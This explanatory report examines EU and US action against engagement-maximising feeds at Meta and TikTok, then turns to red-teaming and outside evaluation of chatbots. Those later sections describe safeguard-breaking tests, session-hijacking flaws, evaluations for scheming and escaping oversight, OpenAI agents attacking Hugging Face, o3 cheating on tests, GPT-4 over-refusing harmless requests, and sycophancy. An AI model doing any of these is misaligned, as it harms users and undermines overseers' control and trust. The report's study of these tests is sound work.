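The November demands would change the feed that everyone gets. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, which already applies, instead gives users an alternative by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling.

TikTok's alternative shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world, since the alternative need not be chronological. This breaks the loop in the dieting example because the girl's own viewing no longer affects what she sees next, but popularity is still a measure of engagement, added up across other people. The alternatives on Facebook and Instagram include posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

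Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen a non-profiled feed back to the profiled one when they left that feed or reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta, and on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in the group's favour. The court held that a choice which does not last undermines the purpose of the Act, and that Meta's design was a prohibited dark pattern. It ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option easy for Dutch users to reach and to keep their choice, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

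The ruling was an interim order from fast-track proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal. The maximum penalty equals about 15 minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the embarrassment of defying a court put more pressure on Meta than the money did. Still, while the Commission's larger cases were pending, a small organisation obtained an enforceable order about a feed, because Article 38 sets a concrete duty that a judge can check by opening the app.

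The ruling changed the interface but not the objective of Meta's profiled feed, so its benefit depends on how many people switch away from that feed. Platforms have published little data on this, but the low use of other optional tools, such as break reminders, suggests that the number may be small. A lasting setting should at least help people who have already decided to switch.

How much they gain is also uncertain. The best evidence on chronological feeds comes from the 2020 election experiment with Meta, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in 2023. The experiment followed consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months.

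People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from politically moderate friends. Their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility towards the other side did not measurably change.

Facebook's emergency measures complicate the experiment's results. The experiment also changed the feed for individuals while everyone around them kept writing posts for the ranked one. Its main outcomes were political, so it can't show whether such a feed would reduce the harms at issue in the Commission's cases, which are teenagers' poor sleep and worry about their bodies. The fall in time spent explains why a company paid by advertisers would rather not make such a feed the default, or let users' choice of it persist.

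### The rule on engagement signals in the KIDS Act

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The rule would apply across platforms without the Commission having to bring a case against each one, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. Isola mentions another planned law, the Digital Fairness Act, which may require companies to let consumers turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

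The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time, but the KIDS Act's proposed rule would let a platform keep using it alongside something else. If "solely" keeps its ordinary meaning, a feed that added a child's "worthwhile" verdict to its score with a weight of 20 would comply, and it would still show video A first. Legislators could close this gap by requiring platforms to put explicit signals ahead of viewing time when the two conflict. An inspector could then test compliance much as Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok, with accounts that watch videos on a subject to the end and ask not to see it again.

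## The US states' settlements with Meta and TikTok

The European Commission's findings against TikTok's and Meta's feeds were still provisional in early December 2026. By then most American states had a binding settlement with Meta over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, and Alabama had one with TikTok. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can sue under consumer protection laws similar to the FTC Act. In these cases they negotiated over product design as well as money.

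Thirty-three states sued Meta in October 2023, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*. They claimed that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young people, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 in breach of the federal children's privacy law.

The states targeted Meta's designs and statements partly because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta argued that the law also protected it from these claims. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a detailed review of the court documents, reports that the highest court in Massachusetts rejected that defence in April 2026 in the state's own case about Meta's design.

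### What Meta's own documents contained

Some of the most damaging documents concerned a 2020 experiment, which Horwitz (2025) described for Reuters in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week without it, participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. A company spokesman said the method was flawed. Participants knew they had quit, which could have influenced their answers, but Meta was better placed than anyone to run a stronger test.

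Other filings suggest that Meta weighed safety features against growth. Time magazine reported in November 2025 on a plaintiffs' brief alleging that in 2019 Instagram's researchers recommended making teenagers' accounts private by default. The growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result, and the company did not apply the setting to all teenagers until 2024. Amazon's Prime department and TikTok's screen-time team worked under similar limits.

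The states also accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting the "Take a Break" feature even though very few teenagers used it, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a judge ordered Meta to provide updated figures on time spent after the attorneys general argued that Meta had skewed its earlier figures downward.

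Plaintiffs chose which of these documents to highlight, and Meta denies the claims. The documents are better evidence of what Meta's staff knew than of how much harm the platforms did.

### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Two juries ruled against Meta within two days in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman known in court as K.G.M., and awarded $6 million. Meta took in about that much from advertising every 13 minutes that spring. The verdict mattered because thousands of individuals and school districts had brought similar claims. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $18 billion. But a company can pay damages for past harm without changing its product.

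New Mexico took Meta to trial, alleging that the company's design choices and deceptive statements had exposed children to harms including sexual exploitation. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set penalties of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In August, after a second phase on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, the court ordered it to pay another $567 million towards repairing the damage. The New Mexico Legislature's briefing on the case, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), gives a total of $942 million and a mitigation period of five years. This case is separate from the state's Cambridge Analytica case, which went to a jury in September.

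The court also limited under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day on average. Because the limit is monthly, a teenager could still spend nine hours a day on the app for ten days before reaching it.

### Who signed the Meta settlement, and for how much

The multistate trial, led by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Meta and the states agreed on terms in the trial's second week, after more than two years of negotiations. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on 26 August by signing a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have accepted. *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) confirms the approval, although several announcements that day described it as still to come.

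The attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories signed, 51 in all. Meta counts 52 because it includes Texas, which made a separate agreement.

Press reports give different totals for Meta's payments partly because some include its separate agreement with Texas. Under the multistate settlement, Meta must pay $11.66 billion in ten yearly instalments, $75 million towards the states' costs, and $459 million to settle complaints about sharing Facebook users' data with third parties. These guaranteed payments total about $12.2 billion. Another $5.02 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do, for a maximum of $17.2 billion. The figure of roughly $18 billion combines the multistate settlement with the Texas agreement, according to *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think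 tank in Washington.

The sum is large for a consumer protection case but modest for Meta. The company earned $59.36 billion in advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so each guaranteed yearly instalment equals less than two days of that revenue.

### What teenagers will see

The central term is a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined. When a teenager reaches it, the covered parts of both apps stop working until midnight. Meta must count linked accounts together and look for unlinked ones that belong to the same person. Only a supervising parent can loosen the limit.

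Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. If a girl spends 90 minutes on short videos, 40 minutes messaging friends and 25 minutes on one long video, she still has 30 minutes left, even though she has used the apps for more than two and a half hours. When her time runs out, Meta isn't allowed to suggest that she switch to messages or long videos, but she can still open them herself.

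Meta must also block access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent changes the setting. It must silence most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. Instagram had already muted teenagers' notifications overnight since launching Teen Accounts in September 2024, so the overnight requirement mainly obliges Meta to keep a feature it had introduced voluntarily.

Teenagers will still get a personalised feed by default, contrary to some reports, but Meta must let them make a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow their default home feed. Meta must offer this option within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It may not preselect either answer. A parent who supervises the account can choose the chronological feed, and the teenager then needs permission to change back.

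| Term | Type |
|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | Constraint |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m. | Constraint |
| Muted notifications at night and in school hours | Constraint |
| Measures to interrupt repeated exposure to sensitive themes | Constraint |
| Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and a notice after 15 minutes without a break | Interface |
| Hidden like and reaction counts | Interface |
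| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Interface |
| Optional chronological feed | Interface |
| Optional switch to turn off autoplay | Interface |

None of these terms changes what the personalised feed maximises. The measures against repetition come closest, because they affect which posts Meta recommends. They resemble TikTok's dispersion models and cover subjects such as dieting, muscular bodies and experiences of mental distress. The settlement treats them as already in place on Instagram, which must maintain them, and requires Facebook to have them by the end of February 2027.

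The daily limit could still affect Meta's incentives. If a boy would otherwise scroll for four hours, Meta can no longer gain a fifth hour by making the feed more compelling. But if he would have stopped after 80 minutes, Meta can still gain up to 40 more minutes by making the feed harder to leave. Meta also gains when teenagers spend time on long videos instead, which PPC Land describes as an incentive to steer them towards longer formats. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict such a shift.

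### EPIC's criticism and the states' reply

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, called the commitments an improvement but objected that they leave the engagement-driven system "substantially intact". EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) argues mainly that Meta can still use data about teenagers' behaviour to work out how to keep them in the app, and that the chronological feed, which EPIC considers the strongest remedy, is only an option. It also says that many of the terms overlap with features Meta already claims to offer.

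EPIC would have platforms, by default and for every user, shape a feed only with data on preferences the user has expressed. Only adults could opt in to a feed built on engagement. This would change the feed's objective, much as the Commission has asked TikTok to do.

The states answer by pointing to enforcement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the terms as "real enforceable protections" and cites an independent auditor with wide access to information. A promise that a court can enforce is worth more than the same promise in a press release, as Facebook's abandoned election measures showed. But enforcement does not answer EPIC's main point, because an auditor can confirm that Meta cuts teenagers off after two hours while the feed still maximises engagement during those two hours.

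The auditing terms are stronger than those in several earlier cases. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general choose the auditor together, and Meta pays. The auditor has access to internal documents, staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, and the auditor must approve the plan. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

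The auditor must publish a summary of each yearly report. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, who expects that the states will have to keep the full reports confidential. The settlement also forbids Meta from making misleading claims about its safety features, which bears directly on the "Take a Break" complaint. The auditor does not check whether Meta complies with this term, and the states can enforce it only if a majority of the committee agrees.

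In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Clay Calvert (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute takes a more forgiving view of what the states obtained. He points out that a settlement is a compromise in which nobody gets everything, and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with one. That is a fair reason not to judge the states against an ideal outcome, but it doesn't show whether the compromise will help teenagers.

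The states may also have won more by settling than they could have through a law or a court order. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers doubted whether the terms would have survived a constitutional challenge if a law or a court had imposed them. The concern is that freedom of speech in the United States can protect a company's choices about what to publish. A demand to change the ranking formula would probably have met the same objection. That objection might have failed, though, since a federal judge ruled on 5 August, three weeks before the settlement, that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech.

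The lawsuits probably caused at least some of these changes. Meta agreed to the hard limit only once a trial was under way, after a former child safety leader had testified against it and before Zuckerberg had to testify. Pending legislation in California also put pressure on the company. It is less clear how much the lawsuits contributed to the older features. Meta launched Teen Accounts 11 months after the states sued, but parents, journalists and legislators were also pressing it to act at the time.

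### Why Meta wants its rivals to follow

If only one company limits use, its users may switch to other apps. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who face a restriction on one app "simply move to another", and calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules.

Suppose a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and two on TikTok. Instagram then applies a two-hour limit, and she moves half of the lost hour to TikTok. Her total falls by only 30 minutes, and TikTok has 30 more minutes to show her ads. If TikTok also had a two-hour limit, her total would fall by the full hour. Meta loses an hour either way, but when only Instagram has a limit, a competitor profits from it. Meta's loss could then grow over time, because friends and video creators tend to go where the audience is.

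The settlement builds this problem into its terms. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent duties, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily with an auditor's certificate, Meta's rules become stricter:

| | Meta alone | If all three rivals follow |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour per app, two hours in total |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
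| Duration of these limits | Five years | Until August 2036 |

Most of the other duties last ten years in any case. Meta's public appeal named only TikTok and YouTube, but the stricter rules cannot take effect without Snap.

The extra $5.02 billion depends on the same condition and on rivals with yearly profits above $10 billion agreeing to payments at least as large as Meta's contingent ones. States that never meet the conditions lose the money. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) describes this as a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and knows of no precedent.

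The bounty may be good for teenagers, since it gives attorneys general a reason to close the gap that would otherwise let teenagers' use shift between apps. It also favours some rules over others, because a state that held out for changes to TikTok's ranking formula would earn nothing extra for them and could lose money through the delay. The states had far more say here than civil-rights enforcers had over the employers' procedures that Edelman studied, but a standard that suits Meta could still become the industry norm without anyone having tested it.

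Meta's terms can also become looser. If a state gives Snap, TikTok or YouTube an easier deal on time limits, age checks or auditing, it must offer Meta equally favourable terms. A lenient settlement with one of those companies could weaken the protection that the state's teenagers have on Meta's platforms.

### TikTok's settlement with Alabama

Alabama, which had signed the Meta settlement, settled its own lawsuit against TikTok about a month later. TikTok agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million at first, and $300 million in total if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller points out that this deal drew much less attention than Meta's. Alabama filed in court late on a Friday afternoon, and the official copy of the agreement could not be searched.

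Meta's extra payments depend on rivals accepting similar duties, while TikTok's depend on more states settling with it. That gives Alabama's attorney general a financial reason to hope other states settle with TikTok, even if one of them could win better terms at trial.

TikTok's product concessions look similar to Meta's and in places use identical language, but Keller identifies differences in the protections for teenagers. TikTok's terms with Alabama could also affect Meta. If they are equivalent to Meta's, they bring the stricter rules for Facebook and Instagram closer in that state, but if they are more lenient, Meta can ask Alabama to relax Meta's terms.

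The For You feed matters more to TikTok than the personalised feed does to Facebook, where many people came to see their friends. A chronological option like Meta's would therefore change less on TikTok, because a teenager who follows few accounts would have little to watch and good reason to switch back. To change TikTok's objective, the settlement would have to limit the use of viewing time in the ranking score. The Commission called on TikTok in February to adapt its recommender system, and in November it asked the company to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations.

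### What limits on use can be expected to do

A two-hour daily limit on Instagram and Facebook probably has no effect on most teenagers but a large effect on the minority who would otherwise exceed it. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported spending an average of 0.9 hours a day on Instagram, compared with 1.9 on YouTube and 1.5 on TikTok. These averages don't show how many teenagers are heavy users, and people estimate their own use badly.

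Experiments that asked young people to cut back on social media have had encouraging results. In *No More FOMO* (2018), Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked 143 American students either to use Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat as usual or to limit each to ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the students with limits were less lonely and less depressed than the others. *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress* (Thai, Davis and colleagues, 2023) studied 220 students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Half were asked to use social media on their phones for less than an hour a day. They averaged 78 minutes, compared with 188 in the other group, and came to feel better about their weight and appearance.

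Both studies were small, and the participants knew what the researchers hoped to find. Larger experiments have found smaller effects. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. That would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a later study with Meta, Allcott's team asked people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.041 in the Instagram group. The Instagram effect seemed to come from women under 25, though the researchers treated that finding as exploratory.

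Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review combined 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media harms teenagers, objected that the review mixed very short breaks, when people may miss the apps, with longer ones that have better results. Their disagreement has limited bearing on the settlement, because most of these studies tested a much bigger reduction in use than Meta's limit will require, and almost nobody in them was under 18.

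The 2020 study also bears on Meta's warning about rivals, because it suggests that not every hour people stop spending on an app goes to a competitor. People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and they spent less time on other social media too. They watched more television and saw more of their friends and family. This doesn't refute Meta, because the participants were adults who had agreed to a break, not teenagers who had just been shut out of an app.

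Some people want help using social media less. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered American smartphone users a tool for setting their own daily limits, and use of social media and similar apps fell by 16%. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, which is a rough measure of how much more people use these apps than they would choose to on reflection. This is also an argument for limits that teenagers cannot dismiss in a weak moment.

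Compulsory limits in Asia had disappointing results. From 2011 until the end of 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours as Meta's block. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi et al., 2018) found practically no lasting effect on internet use. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined billions of hours of play and found no evidence that heavy gaming fell, though they could not separate children from adults.

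Children could get around those rules by using an adult's identity or going to other platforms. The age checks and account linking in Meta's settlement are meant to prevent children from passing as adults. If Meta uses a commercial method to check ages, then by August 2027 it may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. The settlement cannot stop children from going to TikTok, YouTube or Snapchat while those remain available all night.

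The average improvement will therefore probably be small, with larger gains for teenagers who now use Instagram for several hours a day and for those whose sleep it interrupts. Hiding like counts may add little. Instagram's own pilot found no change in overall well-being, according to slides The Wall Street Journal published in 2021.

No results exist yet. The pauses and the chronological option are due in late December 2026, and the daily limit and night-time block by late February 2027. The first public summary of an audit will come months after that. The auditor will receive data on how well the pauses work, but those data could easily measure minutes of use rather than sleep or mood. Meta announced that it would also set up an independent foundation to study social media with data from consenting users. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the signed agreement, so the states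 cannot require Meta to set it up.

Meta's duties apply only in the places that signed the settlement, and Florida did not sign. If Meta applies its limits only in the states that require them, researchers could compare teenagers' sleep and total screen time in Florida with those in Georgia and Alabama, before and after February 2027, without Meta's help. They would have to account for Florida's own social media laws and TikTok's new duties in Alabama.

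## Red-teaming of chat models before release

Auditors will check Meta's new limits on apps that teenagers have used for years. Chatbot developers, by contrast, let some outsiders red-team a model before release, when the developers can still fix faults before they affect the public.

Developers often act on what these testers find, sometimes within a day. But most tests check for harm that a user could do to other people, an attacker could do to a user, or a model could do by escaping its developer's control. Few check whether what a chatbot maximises differs from what serves its user.

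### How a finding enters training

The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, describes how the company trained the model. GPT-4 first learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. People then ranked its answers from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a second program, the reward model, to predict those rankings. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to give answers that the reward model scored highly, and this score became the main part of GPT-4's objective.

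When testers found a request that drew out a harmful answer, OpenAI could use it as follows:

1. It added the testers' prompts to its training data, along with prompts from ordinary users who had consented and prompts that other models had written.
2. Staff wrote a rubric, a set of multiple-choice rules for judging answers to that kind of request.
3. A copy of GPT-4 graded each new answer against the rubric, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or a harmful answer.
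4. During training, OpenAI added this grade to the reward on the selected prompts. It weighted the grade heavily enough to outweigh the reward model where the two conflicted.
5. Staff also trained separate filters to detect harmful content and people who repeatedly asked for it.
6. Testers tried again on the new version.

Suppose someone asks for help with a crime. The reward model scores a full answer 0.9 and a refusal 0.4, because raters tend to like full answers. If the rubric adds 0.3 for a proper refusal, the refusal scores 0.7, still below the full answer. If it adds 0.6, the refusal scores 1.0, above the full answer. Adding these points is an objective-level change because it alters what training rewards.

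But the change applies only where someone has written a rubric. Suppose another user asks what the chatbot thinks of a weak business plan, and the reward model gives a flattering answer 0.8 and a frank one 0.6. The rubric on crime does not cover this question, so the flattering answer still scores higher, however heavily OpenAI weights refusals. A rubric that added 0.3 for frankness would reverse the order, but a developer will write one only if it thinks flattery is a failure worth testing for.

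The repairs also made an early version of GPT-4 refuse harmless requests and hedge too much, so OpenAI began rewarding the model for answering requests that OpenAI knew were safe. It had GPT-4 rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that looked as similar as possible, then trained the model to answer those. This supports the pessimists' prediction that repairs create new problems, although OpenAI noticed this one before launch and had a way to reduce it.

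### GPT-4's testers and OpenAI's figures

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, when the model finished its initial training. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet. Other testers got the early version to write hate speech, encourage self-harm and help plan attacks.

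OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of red-teamers shaped what they looked for. Most had advanced degrees or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought its approach probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. It mentioned sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, only in a footnote, where it noted that the tendency can get worse in larger models. Two years later, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users.

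OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, its previous model, to respond to requests for forbidden content, and that it followed the company's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. On a standard set of sentence openings, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

These figures do not show how much the red-teaming contributed, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. A better test would give GPT-4 the same prompts before and after the repairs, but OpenAI mostly illustrated that difference with hand-picked examples. It did report that its work on false statements raised accuracy from about 30% in an earlier version to about 60% on questions designed to draw out falsehoods. As part of that work, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong to help train the reward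 model, so users' complaints can also change a chatbot's objective.

No public evidence shows that outside testers have delayed the release of a major chat model. The closest case is GPT-4, which OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching. OpenAI said it waited partly to avoid encouraging a race between companies, and did not attribute the wait to any particular finding. Forecasters it hired predicted that waiting another six months would slow such a race further, but OpenAI released the model without the extra delay.

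### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now do much of the outside testing. They began by testing single models shortly before release. UK AISI lists a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024 and a joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 that December. Britain has given its institute £360 million, while the American centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

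OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a closer arrangement, in which the British institute began testing safeguards in May 2025. These safeguards were meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The institute attacked the prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week and continued this work through both releases that summer.

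The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI repaired faulty product settings, fixed the way it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a general way around them took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

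The American centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user, and later attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over a session and act as the user on other websites. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix clearly benefited users, although it is not known whether anyone had exploited the flaws.

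Both bodies also tested the filters around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Their findings led Anthropic to change the filters' architecture, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. UK AISI reports dozens of vulnerabilities from its biosecurity work with the two companies.

Most accounts of these successes come from the companies and agencies involved, which have reasons to present the work favourably. Still, the speed is impressive compared with the roughly two years the European Commission took to reach its first provisional findings on TikTok's addictive design. Weekly meetings come much closer to the frequent corrections that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires. The developer's interests also helped, since OpenAI gains nothing from a flaw that lets a stranger into its customers' accounts, just as the facial analysis companies gained nothing from their errors.

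The cooperation is voluntary, however, so British officials and experts can lose access to a model when they most want to test it. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, according to results OpenAI published that August (OpenAI, 2025). The exchange could reveal problems that a developer's own tests had missed, giving the developer time to fix them in the next version, but it came too late to keep a bad model off the market.

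VentureBeat reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, generally resisted attempts to get around their safeguards. Anthropic said its tests put models in difficult, simulated, high-stakes situations "rather than ordinary use cases". Many tests involved long conversations, which can expose problems that a single question would miss. But a long conversation with a simulated user shows little about how a real person fares after relying on a chatbot for two months.

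### Assessors inside the companies

By 2026 many testers thought that examining a finished model was no longer enough. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour by AI systems, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst incidents happen long before release. Its example was an attack that year by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the final version could not have caught this attack.

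METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR still found that o3 tended to cheat on tests. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates.

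After the Hugging Face attack became public, both companies promised in September 2026 to let outsiders work inside them with access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms of three arrangements differ considerably:

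| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from December 2026 |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models covertly work against their developers' controls | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
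| Limits on publishing | Anthropic cannot block a report but can remove set kinds of information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | The same, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will also search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run for behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

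Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access", but the research group Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access it received was not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objects that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

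Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise but points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit credible outsiders. This is also the arrangement's weakness, because a company can narrow access it gave voluntarily.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report, shows why publishing rights matter. The nonprofit examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose this, and listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. NPR notes that the report nevertheless raised concern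 about AI systems building their successors and led to calls for regulation.

Transluce's complete findings also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and the terms it lists do not include any power to delay a release.

### What the tests leave out

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what outsiders examined in GPT-5: working alone for long periods, scheming, deception, escaping oversight, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested GPT-5.6 for deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026. The embedded assessors examine similar subjects. A model could pass every one of these tests and still encourage its users' bad decisions, though the risks they cover are serious and some could harm far more people than a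 flattering chatbot would.

OpenAI takes advice on mental health and well-being from a network of physicians and an expert council. It describes them as advisory groups, separate from the outside evaluations on its list. Some earlier red-teaming came closer to ordinary use. In the last phase of red-teaming GPT-4o, 65 testers held spoken conversations through the phone app, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. But they were exploring the model's abilities and looking for failures such as illegal content, misinformation and bias, not using the product in their daily lives.

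OpenAI had raters compare GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 5,214 real prompts and judge which one the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of prompts. This test measures how well a model serves users, but only one answer at a time, and the raters did not experience the consequences of the answers.

Short tests can also miss uncommon failures. Suppose a chatbot endorses a harmful decision in one conversation out of 200. A tester who holds 50 conversations has a 78% chance of never seeing this. A user who has five conversations a day with it for eight weeks has a 75% chance of seeing it at least once. A large team of testers would also see it, but each answer might look kind and sensible to anyone who did not know what happened next.

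A developer could test for this by randomly assigning consenting adults to use one of two versions of a model for eight weeks. It could then ask them whether they stood by the decisions they had made with the chatbot's help, and whether they were sleeping, working and seeing friends as much as before. Such a trial would delay a release by two months unless the developer ran it on a small group after launch. None of the published outside evaluations of GPT-4, GPT-5 or GPT-5.6 described here was a trial of this kind.

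### Patches and changes to the objective

Red-teaming may fix only the answers that testers complain about. A model that learns to refuse one wording of a request may accept another. OpenAI called GPT-4 "quite brittle" even after training on human preferences. Training on people's attempts to get around the safeguards helped but did not solve the problem. The counterargument is that new rewards and training data change what the model maximises, so the improvement can spread to requests nobody tested.

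The documented cases give each side some support:

| Case | What outside testing helped change | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Training prompts and rewards | Objective, for selected kinds of request |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, British tests, 2025 | Filters, enforcement and product settings | Constraint |
| ChatGPT Agent, American tests, 2025 | Two security flaws | Security repair |
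| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Design of the filters | Constraint |

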